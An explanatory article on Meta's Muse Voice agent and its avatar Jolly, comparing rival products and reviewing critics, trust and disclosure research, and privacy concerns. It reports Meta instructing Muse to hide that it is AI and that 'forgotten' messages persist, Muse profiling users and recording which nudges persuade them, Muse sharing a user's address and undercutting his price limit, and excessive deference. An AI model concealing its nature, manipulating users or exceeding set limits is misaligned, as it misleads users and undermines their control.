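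Those characters did not speak at launch. Users typed a question, and the character replied in text with a facial expression, such as a laugh or an eye roll. Zuckerberg promised audio within a year, but Meta dropped the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, less than a year after announcing them. They had faces and personalities, but unlike Muse Voice, they had no voice and could not act on users' accounts.

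Character.AI, whose users create and talk to fictional characters, at first developed voice calls and moving faces separately. It introduced two-way voice calls, without a moving face, in June 2024. In April 2025 it announced AvatarFX, which turns a picture into a video of a character speaking or singing. AvatarFX made clips to watch and share, not calls that could respond to the user. Later that year, the company's researchers described a system for live, generated video calls, but a research system is weaker evidence than a product people can use.

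The clearest example of a rival voice mode with a face came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025, almost sixteen months before Muse Voice, xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, beginning with Ani, a young woman in the style of Japanese animation, and Rudy, a red panda. Their faces and bodies moved as they talked aloud in live conversation. Both were predesigned 3D characters, which xAI presented as company and entertainment. A user could chat with Ani about a trip, but xAI did not present Ani as an agent that would read the user's email and book the hotel.

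Microsoft came closer to combining the parts. In October 2025 it introduced Mico, an optional character for Copilot's voice mode that looks like a soft, floating blob with a face. Mico moved and changed colour and expression as the user talked, so Jolly was not the first face on a mainstream assistant to react while listening. The same updates let users link Copilot to Outlook, Gmail and other accounts and search them in ordinary language.

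Microsoft had also begun testing generated faces a few weeks earlier. Copilot Portraits let adults in a few countries hold voice conversations with one of 40 illustrated people, for up to 20 minutes a day. The faces came from VASA-1, a Microsoft model that can animate a single portrait to match speech. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had a cartoon that reacted to speech, faces that a model animated live, and an assistant with access to email, but it had not clearly combined all three in one finished product.

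Smaller companies had gone further with realism. Tavus' *Griffin* advertises an AI system for live video calls and reports that 48% of the people who talked to it took it for a real person. The figure comes from the company selling the product, and it would depend heavily on who the callers were, how long they talked and what they expected. Even a much lower figure would make Griffin more humanlike than a fuzzy cartoon. Meta was probably not the first company to offer a convincing video call with an AI.

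Tavus also casts doubt on the narrower claim that Muse was the first agent with a face. In November 2025 it introduced PALs, AI characters that people could text, phone or meet on video. Tavus said PALs could also manage calendars and send emails, which is nearly the full set of features Meta offered a year later. But Tavus was a small company that mainly sold its technology to other businesses, and its product reached far fewer people than Meta's app, which had more than ten million American downloads.

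### Do OpenAI's Dots speak?

Dots are OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the Muse agent, and they came out after Muse's release but before its first voice calls. OpenAI's release notes describe them as always-on agents that work towards a goal between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer, as each Muse does. The user connects the apps the dot needs and decides what it may do on its own.

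OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September 2026, three weeks after Meta released Muse. Access was much narrower than for Muse, which was limited to the United States but free to try. Dots went first to adults on ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium plans, and the cheapest Pro plan costs $100 a month. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not get one at launch.

A dot can have a colourful character with accessories such as a beret, a bow tie or glasses. Sataua reported on 2 October, before Muse's calls came out, that users could skip the character and the name. OpenAI said that distinct appearances help people tell agents apart when several share a workspace, and that animated cues show when an agent is working.

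There is no sign that the characters talk. According to OpenAI's release notes, people can reach their dot through the ChatGPT app and, from 28 October, some Pro users in the United States can also reach it by text message. OpenAI's help page on voice lists spoken conversation in ordinary chats, ChatGPT Work and the desktop app, but not calls with a dot's character. In the desktop app, people can use voice to ask about their agents, which is closer to getting a progress report than to speaking with the agents themselves.

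Dots caught up with Muse on shopping on 13 November, eight days after Muse Voice launched, when OpenAI announced a wallet that lets a dot pay for things. The user reviews the seller, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The wallet gives the seller a substitute for the real card details, much as Link does for Muse. In mid-November the two agents could do similar things with a user's money, but only Muse had a character that talked to the user about it.

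### What was new about Muse Voice

Meta wasn't the first company to give an AI a face that talked and reacted in live conversation, and Muse wasn't the first assistant that could use someone's email or calendar during a call. Reports on the launch that contrast Muse with "voice-only" rivals leave out Ani, Mico and the many products that show text or maps.

Muse Voice's strongest claim to being new is its combination of features. It put a live, generated and customisable face on an agent that already had millions of users, was free for most of them, and could read personal accounts, send approved emails and prepare purchases. Each rival lacked at least one of these features. ChatGPT had voice and access to accounts but no face. Dots had access to accounts and a character, but apparently no speech. Grok's companions had speech and a character but didn't run errands, and Tavus had most of the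 technology but lacked the audience.

gen-ai.news' *Meta gives its Muse AI agent video avatars* (2026) reached a similar judgement on 24 September, after the preview and six weeks before the calls came out. The article noted that several companies had tried giving AI a face, and saw the step forward in attaching one to an agent that also handles email and files. At the same conference, Meta announced that Muse would get its own email address and the ability to operate a Mac, so the character was becoming more expressive while the software behind it gained more power.

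Whether Muse was first depends on the definition, mainly because of Microsoft's Copilot, which also had a very large audience. Microsoft introduced Mico, a cartoon that reacts, alongside Copilot's links to email and files in October 2025. If a reacting cartoon on an assistant that can search an inbox counts, Microsoft was more than a year ahead of Meta. Muse has the better claim only if the face must be generated live and the agent must be able to act on the accounts as well as search them.

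## How did reviewers and commentators respond to the face?

Jay Peters tried the calls for The Verge and found that Muse replied quickly, with some pauses. The pauses are not very surprising, since Muse sometimes has to look something up before it can answer. He also found that its avatar felt "a little uncanny", a word usually used for something lifelike enough to be unsettling.

Peters was describing an avatar in conversation, but much of the criticism of Muse's face appeared in September and October, when Jolly was a mascot that nobody could call yet.

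### The first days of the calls

Other early coverage was lighter. On 5 November, *Meta's Muse AI can do TikTok dances now* in Tom's Guide showed readers how to turn their avatar into a dancing video for Instagram Stories. The next day in Android Authority, Gangwar described the voice calls as "yet another useful feature" and put the hundreds of voices, rather than the face, in the headline.

Meta's executives also posted about Muse. Alexandr Wang shared a call in which Euler, his white dog avatar, played a boss who had summoned him for posting too many memes. According to 智东西, when Wang explained that he was using humour to promote Muse, Euler asked whether he had done it during working hours and whether people might think the company endorsed the content. Euler then advised him to keep Muse fun but to label the posts as personal, add a disclaimer and post in his own time. Mark Zuckerberg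 posted a video of an open-mouthed duck nestled against Muse, with a caption meaning roughly "me after today", which 智东西 took as a joke about being unable to stop talking to Muse.

Wang's example is more informative than the duck. The follow-up questions were reasonable for a boss to ask, and they put some pressure on him, which is useful in a rehearsal. But a caller could have heard the same questions without seeing a dog in a green jacket, so the example is little evidence that the face helped. It is evidence about Muse's conversation, though it was chosen by the executive promoting Muse.

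Users who posted about their own calls mostly liked how playful and interactive Muse was. Some complained that it interrupted or repeated itself, but those are turn-taking faults that a caller would notice even with the avatar switched off.

### "Chibi-washing" and surveillance

Dellinger made the most developed argument against Jolly on 24 September, six weeks before the calls, accusing Meta of trying to "chibi-wash" its image. Chibi is a Japanese drawing style that gives characters small bodies and large, childlike heads, so the charge is that Meta was using cuteness to cover up its record on privacy and harm to young people.

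Dellinger mainly criticized the Muse Charm, the keychain device that Zuckerberg had just shown at Connect. Dellinger argued that few people need an AI agent, because agents are mostly good for buying things, and most people have little spare money and enjoy shopping around. A cute toy could reach these people anyway, and carrying it would get them used to having an AI near them that is always on and listening. In Dellinger's view, Meta benefits even if they stop using it, as long as they have signed up, connected their accounts and forgotten to withdraw the permissions after losing interest.

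The Charm's December launch price of $299 weakens one part of this, because that is a lot for a toy aimed at people without spare money. The free app, where the character has been able to talk since November, is a more plausible way for Jolly to reach them.

The point about forgotten permissions is more convincing. Sensor Tower's October estimates imply that most US users, probably millions of people, stopped using Muse within two weeks. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of them had connected an email account, or how many disconnected it when they left. Dellinger gives no evidence that Meta planned for this, but people who have abandoned an app have little reason to check its settings.

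Dellinger also compares Jolly with Meta's smart glasses, which have sold more than nine million pairs although, in Dellinger's view, most people still dislike them. Many people will buy a camera they can wear on their face, but those sales aren't evidence that the design made the buyers or anyone else less concerned about being recorded.

Five days later, Bode (2026) made a similar complaint in *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*, writing that mass surveillance had "never been more adorable". Like Dellinger, he objected mainly to the company behind the mascot. He called Meta an unethical advertising monopoly and said users would now hand it their everyday chores. He also wrote that agents of this kind can access basically everything on a user's computer. This overstates Muse's access, since users choose which accounts to connect, although Meta had just announced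 that Muse would be able to operate a Mac.

On 3 October the Italian news site Il Post extended the warning to OpenAI, whose Dots had come out four days earlier. *Non fatevi intenerire da queste mascotte pucciose* (2026) told readers not to let the cuddly mascots soften them, and pointed out that both companies had introduced them when their reputations were very low. The timing fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because both companies were also launching a new kind of product that needed a recognisable identity, and they might have created mascots for it even if their reputations had been better.

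All three writers assume that a cute character makes people less careful. Experiments can test this psychological claim, but none of the three articles relies on one.

### Is it childish, or just advertising?

A different objection is that the September mascot talks down to adults. Fear (2026) made it in *Meta's new AI avatar is making me feel infantilised*, published on the design site Creative Bloq on 25 September. The site also promoted the article with a headline calling the avatar a "distraction from the bigger picture".

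Those two complaints are easy to confuse, but a person can find Jolly babyish without thinking that Meta has anything to hide, or be delighted by Jolly and still worry about their inbox. Meta addresses the babyishness by letting users replace Jolly with a person or an animal. A more dignified character would distract users just as much, and perhaps more, because adults might take it more seriously.

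The childish look also clashes with the way Meta's staff promoted it. The A.V. Club's *We're aware of Meta's push to sex-meme its AI mascot* reported on the day of Fear's article that employees were posting suggestive memes of Jolly. ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Adults-Only. Why Does It Look Like a Kids' Toy?* (2026) carries a WIRED headline from the following day. The children's advocacy group Fairplay objected to both companies' mascots on 30 September.

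Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and often criticises the technology industry, told Sataua for Fortune's 2 October article, "It's entirely marketing." He thinks the character, Jolly, exists so that journalists will write that Meta has given AI a cute face.

There is a good deal of evidence that Jolly is at least partly marketing. Wang posted memes of it, and Spotify and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, drew their own versions to announce that their services worked with Muse. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that launching a character is like launching a celebrity, because a company can keep using the character in posts, merchandise and lessons on how the product works. When a user posts one of the dancing videos on Instagram, the user's friends see an advertisement for Muse that Meta didn't have to pay for.

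Zitron's word "entirely" became harder to defend after 5 November. He was talking about a mascot that mostly appeared in pictures, but the avatar in a call reacts to the caller, and Meta gives a practical reason for that. The reason may be weak, but callers can judge it because it is a claim about how the product works.

### Reviewers who liked the mascot

Some people who knew the product well thought Meta had done something right. Polat (2026), a product designer who has worked at Netflix and Peloton, published *What Meta Got Right With Muse* on the same day as Sataua's article. Polat agreed with the sceptics that nothing in Muse was fundamentally new, since its main parts had existed in other agents for more than a year. But Polat thought Meta had added good design, product marketing and a business model based on advertising, which together might make agents appeal to ordinary consumers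 for the first time.

Polat and Zitron largely agree about what Meta did but differ over its value. If people avoid a capable tool because it looks like software for programmers, making it look friendly is an improvement for those who then start using it. It would also give people worried about data more reason to worry, because the design would be succeeding at getting more people to use the tool.

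Radochia (2026), who admitted to having been slow to warm to AI, wrote in *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (Android Authority, 6 October) that Muse put users at ease straight away. The mascot greeted new users, who didn't face an intimidating blank page or need to watch a video about writing better prompts. He recommended that anyone new to AI start with Muse.

The mascot was one of several things that made the first few minutes easy, so we can't tell from the review how much it contributed. An app with the same helpful opening and no character might have pleased Radochia nearly as much.

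### The companies' reasons, and Clippy

Meta did not answer Fortune's questions about why it designed Jolly as it did. Its clearest explanation is in its announcement of the calls, which WebWire carried on 5 November. The main reason Meta gives is that the avatar's reactions show callers that Muse is following the conversation. It adds that callers can choose how present the avatar is.

A reacting face shows callers that the connection is working and that Muse is picking up their voice. This is useful on a call with a computer, where silence could mean that it is listening, thinking or broken. But a moving light could also show this, and a live transcript does it better because it includes the words the system heard.

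Meta also says in its announcement that rehearsing aloud feels more like the real thing because the user hears a response and answers it in the moment. Rehearsal is the most convincing use for a face, but a voice can provide this effect without one.

OpenAI's reasons concern a different sort of character, because its Dots have appearances but apparently don't speak. The company told Fortune that it worked with outside designers and drew on Codex Pets, an earlier set of characters for its programming tool. It wanted something approachable that wouldn't get in the way of work. Its other reason, that distinct looks help people tell agents apart, makes sense for an office with six agents but matters little to someone with one Muse.

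Joseph offered a more general defence, saying that characters make an abstract technology easier to talk about. He would sooner tell someone about his "Roomba" than his "autonomous robotic vacuum". But a Roomba has a name and no face, and two of his other examples, Siri and Alexa, became famous mainly as names and voices. His argument supports giving an agent a name and a personality much better than it supports giving it a face.

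He also saw a risk that people who find a character cute and friendly will assume the agent is safe and trustworthy before they have any experience of its work. The companies have a motive to encourage this, since 72% of respondents to a Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites said they would not share their card details with an AI shopping agent.

Joseph's remaining example was Clippy, the animated paperclip that Microsoft added to Office in the 1990s to offer help. Many users found it more annoying than useful because it appeared without being asked, most famously when they started typing a letter, and its advice was often too basic for them. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001.

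Jolly has two advantages over Clippy. It talks only after a user starts a call, and the agent behind it can book a train instead of offering tips on how to do so. Still, most people who disliked Clippy did so because it misjudged what they wanted and interrupted them, which a better drawing would not have fixed.

### Later reviews looked more at the agent

Radochia returned to the subject on 14 November in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, where he decided to stay with Muse "for now". He wrote that both new agents were easier to use than older AI tools, looked friendlier and promised to be more proactive, so friendly looks can't be the whole reason he preferred Muse.

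Two days earlier, *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) had reported that Muse engaged in sexual role-play as real people. That complaint was about what the agent would say.

Jonathan Bell reviewed Muse for the design magazine Wallpaper* on 28 November, after using it for a couple of weeks. In *Extended musings on Meta Muse*, Bell (2026) noted that companies had often tried to give conversational AI a character, but he thought the stakes were much higher this time because the AI belonged to Meta. He called Muse a more anthropomorphic version of an AI assistant, with a chatty manner that hides how much is going on behind it.

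According to Bell, the general view was that Muse:

- could step on people's toes
- sometimes forced its way into a conversation
- could be extremely deferential
- created busywork around tasks that hadn't existed before

He did not measure how common this view was. His own point, which is easier to check, is that Muse needs permission to see a person's inbox, calendar, messages and social media accounts, and even some banking and shopping services, to be of any use.

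This resembles the complaint about Clippy more than anything the critics wrote about Jolly's looks in September does. An assistant that invents chores and interrupts conversations would be tiresome with or without a face. Deference is a problem more specific to the calls. A hiring manager who praises every answer is poor practice for an interview, and an encouraging expression could make weak advice or easy praise more persuasive. Wang's boss did ask awkward questions, but Wang had asked for a difficult meeting and chose to publish the result.

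### What turning the avatar off would solve

Meta's answer to people who dislike the face is that they can have a voice-only call. That deals with some of the objections.

| Objection | Does a voice-only call answer it? |
|---|---|
| The moving avatar feels uncanny (Peters) | Yes |
| The character treats adults like children (Fear) | During the call, yes, but Jolly still greets new users and appears in Meta's promotion |
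| Cuteness distracts people from data collection (Dellinger, Bode, Il Post) | No, because the agent keeps the same access to accounts |
| The character is marketing (Zitron) | No |
| Muse interrupts callers or repeats itself (early users) | No |
| Muse is too deferential and creates busywork (Bell) | No |

If a friendly manner makes people less careful with an agent, hiding the avatar may remove only part of the effect. On a voice-only call, Muse still has a name, remembers what the user told it last week and speaks in a voice they picked from hundreds.

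People who find Jolly creepy or patronising will turn the avatar off, but they were probably already on their guard. Dellinger and Il Post were worried about people who find Jolly adorable, and those people have no reason to turn it off.

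## Does a face change how much people trust an AI and tell it?

Justin Joseph, the public relations professor who spoke to Fortune about Jolly, offered a testable version of the critics' suspicion. He said a friendly character may lead people to conclude that an agent is safe before they have seen its work. He also said people might treat the agent less like software and more like a companion or assistant.

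Joseph said this on 2 October, a month before Muse's calls came out. No published experiment appears to have tested his idea on Muse. The evidence comes from other products, mainly counselling programs, survey interviewers and a financial chatbot.

### Liking, trusting and telling

A face could affect whether a caller likes an AI agent, trusts it or tells it something personal, and it could affect any one of these without affecting the others. A caller might do all three in one call by enjoying the conversation with Jolly, letting Muse book a train without checking the date themselves, and mentioning a medical condition.

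Trust is justified when the agent is about as reliable as the user believes. A smiling cartoon doesn't make Muse any better at reading a timetable, so anyone who relies on it more only because of the smile has no good reason to. But some people trust a reliable tool too little, and a friendly face could, by accident, bring their trust closer to how reliable the tool is.

People can also trust an agent's intentions without trusting its competence. For *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 270 Reddit users in the United States who saw an AI assistant built into a platform. Participants who found the assistant more humanlike also tended to believe more strongly that it wished them well. After accounting for how intelligent the assistant seemed, the researchers found no reliable link between humanlikeness and judgements of its ability or integrity. They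 randomly varied how many functions the assistant displayed and whether it gave a short rationale, but not whether it had a face, so the link between humanlikeness and perceived goodwill is only a correlation.

If this holds for Muse, a humanlike character would reassure people about its intentions when they need to know whether it will follow instructions. In *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, published a month before the calls launched, Grush (2026) retells the story of the man whose address Muse gave to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace. The man also complained that Muse had agreed to a price well below the range he had set. Believing that Muse meant well would not have helped him with either problem.

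### Two older ideas about machines with faces

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply social rules to computers, an idea researchers call "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked, much as they might soften a criticism made to someone's face. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) reviews literature indicating that people tend to treat agents more like other people when the agents have a visible body.

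The other idea is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. People like a robot more as it looks more human, until it looks almost human. Then they find it eerie and like it much less.

Appearance may not be the only thing that makes people uneasy. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people found a computer more unnerving when told it could feel hunger and fear, even though it looked the same. The paper also cites a later analysis in which physical appearance often had the stronger effect.

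A fuzzy creature like Jolly should mostly avoid the uncanny valley. In *User Experience and Socioemotional Evaluation of Virtual Therapist Character Types*, people met several kinds of therapist in virtual reality. They liked the realistic human least, and several called it uncanny, but they responded well to both nonhuman characters. A cartoon design doesn't always prevent this reaction, since Peters still found Muse's avatar a little uncanny after the November launch. Users can also replace Jolly with a human character.

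This helps explain why Meta might choose a cartoon, but the therapist study's results are about whether people enjoyed a character, not whether they trusted it. People might enjoy Jolly's company and still check every booking it makes.

### Does a face make people trust an AI more?

*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a comparison similar to the choice between Muse's voice-only and avatar displays. Participants rated AI peer-support agents that spoke either as a voice alone or through a virtual human. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust was 7.5 for the voice alone and 7.05 for the virtual human. Participants also rated the voice alone as more effective, at 8.15 versus 7.2.

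The gap in trust is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers would usually call small. These are simple averages, so the difference could be due to chance. A virtual human also differs from Jolly, and someone seeking emotional support may not want the same thing as someone booking a hotel. Still, if Joseph's idea were right, we would expect a gap in the other direction.

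In a much larger online experiment with 1,256 people, Reani, He and Bao (2026, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*) varied how humanlike the design of a financial advice chatbot was. Adding an avatar photograph produced only a borderline increase in how humanlike people found the chatbot, and the design accounted for about 1.6% of the variation in their answers.

People's own impressions mattered more. Those who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted its competence and warmth more, and people with more trust saw less risk in following its advice. Among people who knew little about finance, a humanlike impression went with more trust in the chatbot's competence and therefore a lower sense of risk, but among those who knew a lot, it went with a higher sense of risk.

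This supports Joseph on one important point, his worry about people with little experience of judging an agent's work. Radochia recommended Muse to that group in October. But the researchers assigned participants to chatbot designs and could not control how humanlike each person found the chatbot. Some may have described it as humanlike because they had decided its advice was good.

The wider literature is also divided. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) which found that humanlike features reliably increased trust across a wide range of robots and other artificial agents. But they also cite a banking study in which Aubel and colleagues changed only an agent's appearance, and people saw more risk when the agent looked highly humanlike.

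What the agent says may change how people react to its face. Jang and colleagues gave 193 university students one short, scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked either like a machine or like a person. It talked about its own feelings deeply, slightly or not at all. Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little and less close when it disclosed a lot, and their trust moved in the same direction. With the humanlike counsellor, ratings generally rose as the disclosures got deeper.

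Each version of the experiment had only about 32 students, and nobody talked to the counsellor for more than one session. The result is still relevant to Muse because of Meta's instructions for how the agent should speak. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Meta told Muse never to call itself "AI" in voice mode, and to avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions or isn't human. TIME reviewed these instructions in early October, a month before the calls came out, and Meta may have changed them since. If it kept them, callers hear a voice that avoids reminding them it is a machine while they watch a face that reacts to them. An experiment that changes only the face, or only the script, could miss the effect of combining them.

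A face may therefore increase trust for some people, particularly beginners, but simply adding one seems to have a small effect and sometimes to reduce trust. Neither designers nor critics should assume that a character will make people trust a product.

### Do people tell a face more?

If people treat computers as social actors, a friendly face could encourage them to confide in an agent. The face could also make them hold back, because people are more easily embarrassed when someone seems to be looking at them.

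In *Talking surveys*, Krajcovic, Demcak and Kuric (2026) randomly assigned 80 people from the UK's general population to be interviewed by AI, either by speaking to a realistic, animated video avatar or by typing to a chatbot. The AI asked follow-up questions about their answers to two psychological questionnaires. Across 2,265 responses, the people who spoke to the avatar gave more detailed and informative answers and used their time more efficiently. They weren't significantly more satisfied, partly because of delays between turns and because some found the avatar uncanny.

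The avatar group spoke and the chatbot group typed, so the groups differed in more than whether the interviewer had a face. People usually say more than they type, and Krajcovic and colleagues cite research in which spoken survey answers covered more topics than written ones. The fuller answers might have come from the voice, and a voice-only interviewer could have done just as well. The researchers' affiliations include UXtweak, which sells user research tools and so has an interest in the method working.

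Older experiments they review better separate the effect of the face from that of the voice. Lind and colleagues had either an animated character or a voice alone ask people survey questions, and everyone replied in text. People who saw the character disclosed less on sensitive subjects, where an honest answer might make them look bad. Pickard and Roster later found the same effect with both human and computer-generated faces.

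*From robots to chatbots* summarises a study of a counselling chatbot that found a similar result. Users disclosed less when the chatbot had a visual cue, especially if its personality was introverted. The same review entry also links the chatbot's humanlike features to companionship, which does not necessarily rise with disclosure.

However, Krajcovic and colleagues cite work by Laban and Cross showing that social robots and virtual humans can help people get past shame or stigma, for example in health interviews. The setting may explain some of the disagreement, because a patient who came to talk about drinking may welcome a sympathetic face, while someone answering a survey at home has no particular reason to confide in one.

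Even a voice without a face can make people more reserved. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. People disclosed more personal information in text than with either voice, which the researchers suggest is because typing is more private, especially in public. People also disclosed more to the engaging voice than to the neutral one.

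This makes it less likely that a face alone will get people to tell Muse Voice more. A caller on a train probably won't say their bank balance aloud, however sympathetic Jolly looks, but could type it without being overheard. The face might matter more at home. Several weeks of use could also change what people are willing to say, but that depends on the bond they form with the agent as well as on its face.

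### How researchers could test the face by itself

Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, have built a tool to study this question but have not yet reported any results from it. Their software, Deskmate, adds a character to a voice assistant that people already use and moves the character's mouth to match the assistant's audio in a web browser. It worked with ChatGPT and Grok in October 2026.

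A researcher could randomly assign participants to see no character, a still character, or one whose mouth moves, with the same commercial AI answering everyone. If the moving character increased trust but the still one did not, the movement would be a more likely cause than the picture.

However, the conversations would also differ. A person who sees a friendly face may talk more openly, get a more useful reply, and trust the AI because of that reply. Hamada and Gu explain that Deskmate measures the total effect of adding a character, including any changes it causes in the conversation. To measure the effect of the face alone, researchers would have to keep the AI's words the same for everyone, for instance by playing a recording.

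Deskmate also doesn't listen to the user's microphone, so unlike Muse's avatar, its character can't react while the user is talking. Those reactions may be the feature of the face most likely to affect trust.

Muse's settings would allow a better test. Researchers could ask some callers to use voice only and others to use the full-screen avatar, then give both groups a booking with a mistake in it and compare how many people in each group notice it. Meta could also count how many accounts its own users in each group connect afterwards. It does not appear to have published either comparison.

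### Why the answer matters more for Muse than for a chatbot

People who trust a chatbot too much may believe a wrong answer, and with Muse they may also let it act on that answer through their own accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Muse can connect to email, calendars, financial and health apps, and smart home devices.

The experiments measured what people told an AI in conversation, but someone who connects an inbox to Muse can disclose years of messages in a minute without saying anything, including many that other people wrote. If a face made callers slightly shyer but also more comfortable connecting their inbox, it would do little for their privacy.

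People who trust AI more seem willing to delegate more to it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. Greater trust was associated with a stronger preference for automation, as were previous use of AI for the same task and an expectation of saving money. The survey did not involve faces and cannot show that trust caused the preference. But it makes the second half of Joseph's idea plausible, that if a character could increase people's trust in an AI, they might well delegate more to it.

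People who are good at spotting a chatbot's wrong answers may still be beginners at deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), researchers asked 20 people who understood conversational AI to use OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. Twelve had already used a tool that acted on their behalf, but most only a few times. Beginners have little besides an agent's appearance and reputation to judge it by.

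### The privacy objections, and Meta's answers

The main privacy objections to Muse came in early October, before the voice calls. They concern the agent, and most would apply even if it had no character.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, published its objection on 2 October. In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder jokes that Meta markets Muse to collect as much data as possible. She also objects to the word "agent", because it may suggest that the software has a duty to act in its user's best interest, as human agents such as lawyers often do by law. Her point is close to Joseph's concern that a face could mislead people.

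Three days later, Krištopaitytė (2026) warned in the Cybernews article *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse's memory could include information about users' friends, relatives and contacts, who have no way to opt out. If someone emails a friend about a divorce, and that friend trusts Jolly enough to have connected their email, Muse may read about it.

On 6 October, TIME reported on Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in the agent's file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and the people in their chats and emails. The pages can cover how they met, what they argue about and who is allied with whom. Muse also tries to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and records what kinds of prompts work on them. The instructions give the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

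A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings, but said that Muse remembers what matters to people so that it can be helpful, and that users decide how much access it gets and can tell it to forget things. However, TIME found that the message in which a user shared something may stay in the chat after Muse "forgets" it, and that Meta had instructed Muse not to mention this. That instruction is a poor way to earn justified trust, because users need to know a control's limits to judge how well it works.

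Meta has made a clearer promise about advertising. In its September launch statement, it said that Muse doesn't share people's conversations, or the data on their virtual machines, with Meta's advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* called this a real but revocable commitment, since it rests on company policy and not on how the system works. Meta makes most of its money by predicting what people want, so it would have a strong commercial reason to change the policy.

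The promise to keep conversations away from advertising also leaves Meta free to use them in other ways. Axios reported at the launch that Meta can use people's queries by default, although people can opt out of having their interactions train its models. TIME found that Muse agents also pass on general lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta confirmed that it uses these lessons to improve the product.

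Encryption would be a stronger protection. Meta has promised a version of the virtual machine that only the user can unlock, so that the company itself could not read its contents. Meta said in September that this version would arrive later in 2026, and TIME reported in October that it was not yet available.

### Does Meta keep recordings of the calls?

In its 5 November announcement, as published on WebWire, Meta did not say whether it keeps callers' audio, for how long, or whether it trains its speech models on that audio. The announcement covers voices, expressions and how to start a call.

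The September promises may cover some of this. The advertising promise covers conversations, so it should apply to spoken ones, and the training opt-out refers to a person's "interactions", which could include calls. But Meta wrote both before people could call Muse, and neither sets a time limit on storage.

A recording can reveal more than a transcript, such as the caller's tone and accent, a child in the background, or a colleague who never agreed to talk to Muse. Video is less of an issue for now because Meta has not announced a way for callers to show Muse their face.

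Voice data also creates a security risk apart from Meta's policies. Grush reports that Meta fixed a flaw in Muse's Mac app in September. Malicious software already on the computer could have redirected what people dictated and taken over the assistant's privileges. That was before the calls came out, and there is no sign that the flaw affected them.

### Trust at the moment of payment

Many people say they don't want an agent handling their money. In the Vogue Business survey that Sataua cites, 72% would not share their card details, and only 31% would outsource their shopping to an AI agent, even if it understood their taste and purchase history.

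Fortune first reported these figures on 11 September, about two weeks before Meta began promoting Jolly. They show what people said they would refuse, but don't measure whether a face would change their minds. People also often do things they said in a survey they wouldn't do. A fairer test would compare how many people connect a payment method with and without the character on screen.

Meta has tried to make the decision less risky. Besides the approval step and the hidden card details, it says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and that users can see a full record of what the agent has done and plans to do. This is close to what people in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked for in their open-ended answers. They were often happy for AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

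If a friendly face makes people less careful, they could lose money by approving requests they haven't read. Meta's executives have acknowledged that people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex, and a caller who likes Jolly may approve them even faster. Someone who has just enjoyed ten minutes of planning a holiday with it might tap "yes" without noticing that the hotel is for the wrong week.

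## Do a voice and a face make people more attached to an AI?

Since January 2015, Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services for AIBO robot dogs that nobody can repair any more, and one head priest has commemorated nearly 900 of them. Unlike an AIBO, ChatGPT can hold a conversation but has no body. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, more users described the change as a loss and demanded the previous version back. Hamada and Gu mention both cases in their paper on Deskmate, the tool that adds a character to a voice assistant.

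People can evidently become attached to something that has only a body or only conversation. Muse Voice offers both, but nobody appears to have published a weeks-long trial testing whether the face makes people more attached. The main evidence comes from studies of chatbots without faces, conducted before Muse existed.

### How attachment could form

Someone who is worried at two in the morning can call Muse and hear a reply in about a second, while a friend might be asleep or tired of the subject. This speed and constant availability let people turn to the AI whenever they feel the need. These qualities can't be enough to create a bond, though, since cash machines have both and people don't become attached to them.

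The reply also has to respond to what the person said. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had 1,381 people chat for 15 minutes with one of three programs built on the same model: a caring companion called Jessie, a formal assistant, or a program that could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Jessie scored 71 out of 100 for how heard people felt, the assistant 25 and the limited program 12. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the limited program. Feeling heard explained more of Jessie's advantage than how well it kept up the conversation.

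Meta says the avatar reacts so that callers can tell Muse is following along, which is close to what people mean by feeling heard. A character that faces the caller and nods gives signs of attention that text can't. It can seem to make eye contact even when the software can't see the caller's eyes. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review of research on older people, cites studies in which gaze, facial expressions and well-timed gestures made an agent seem more like company. According to the review, it is still unclear which features matter.

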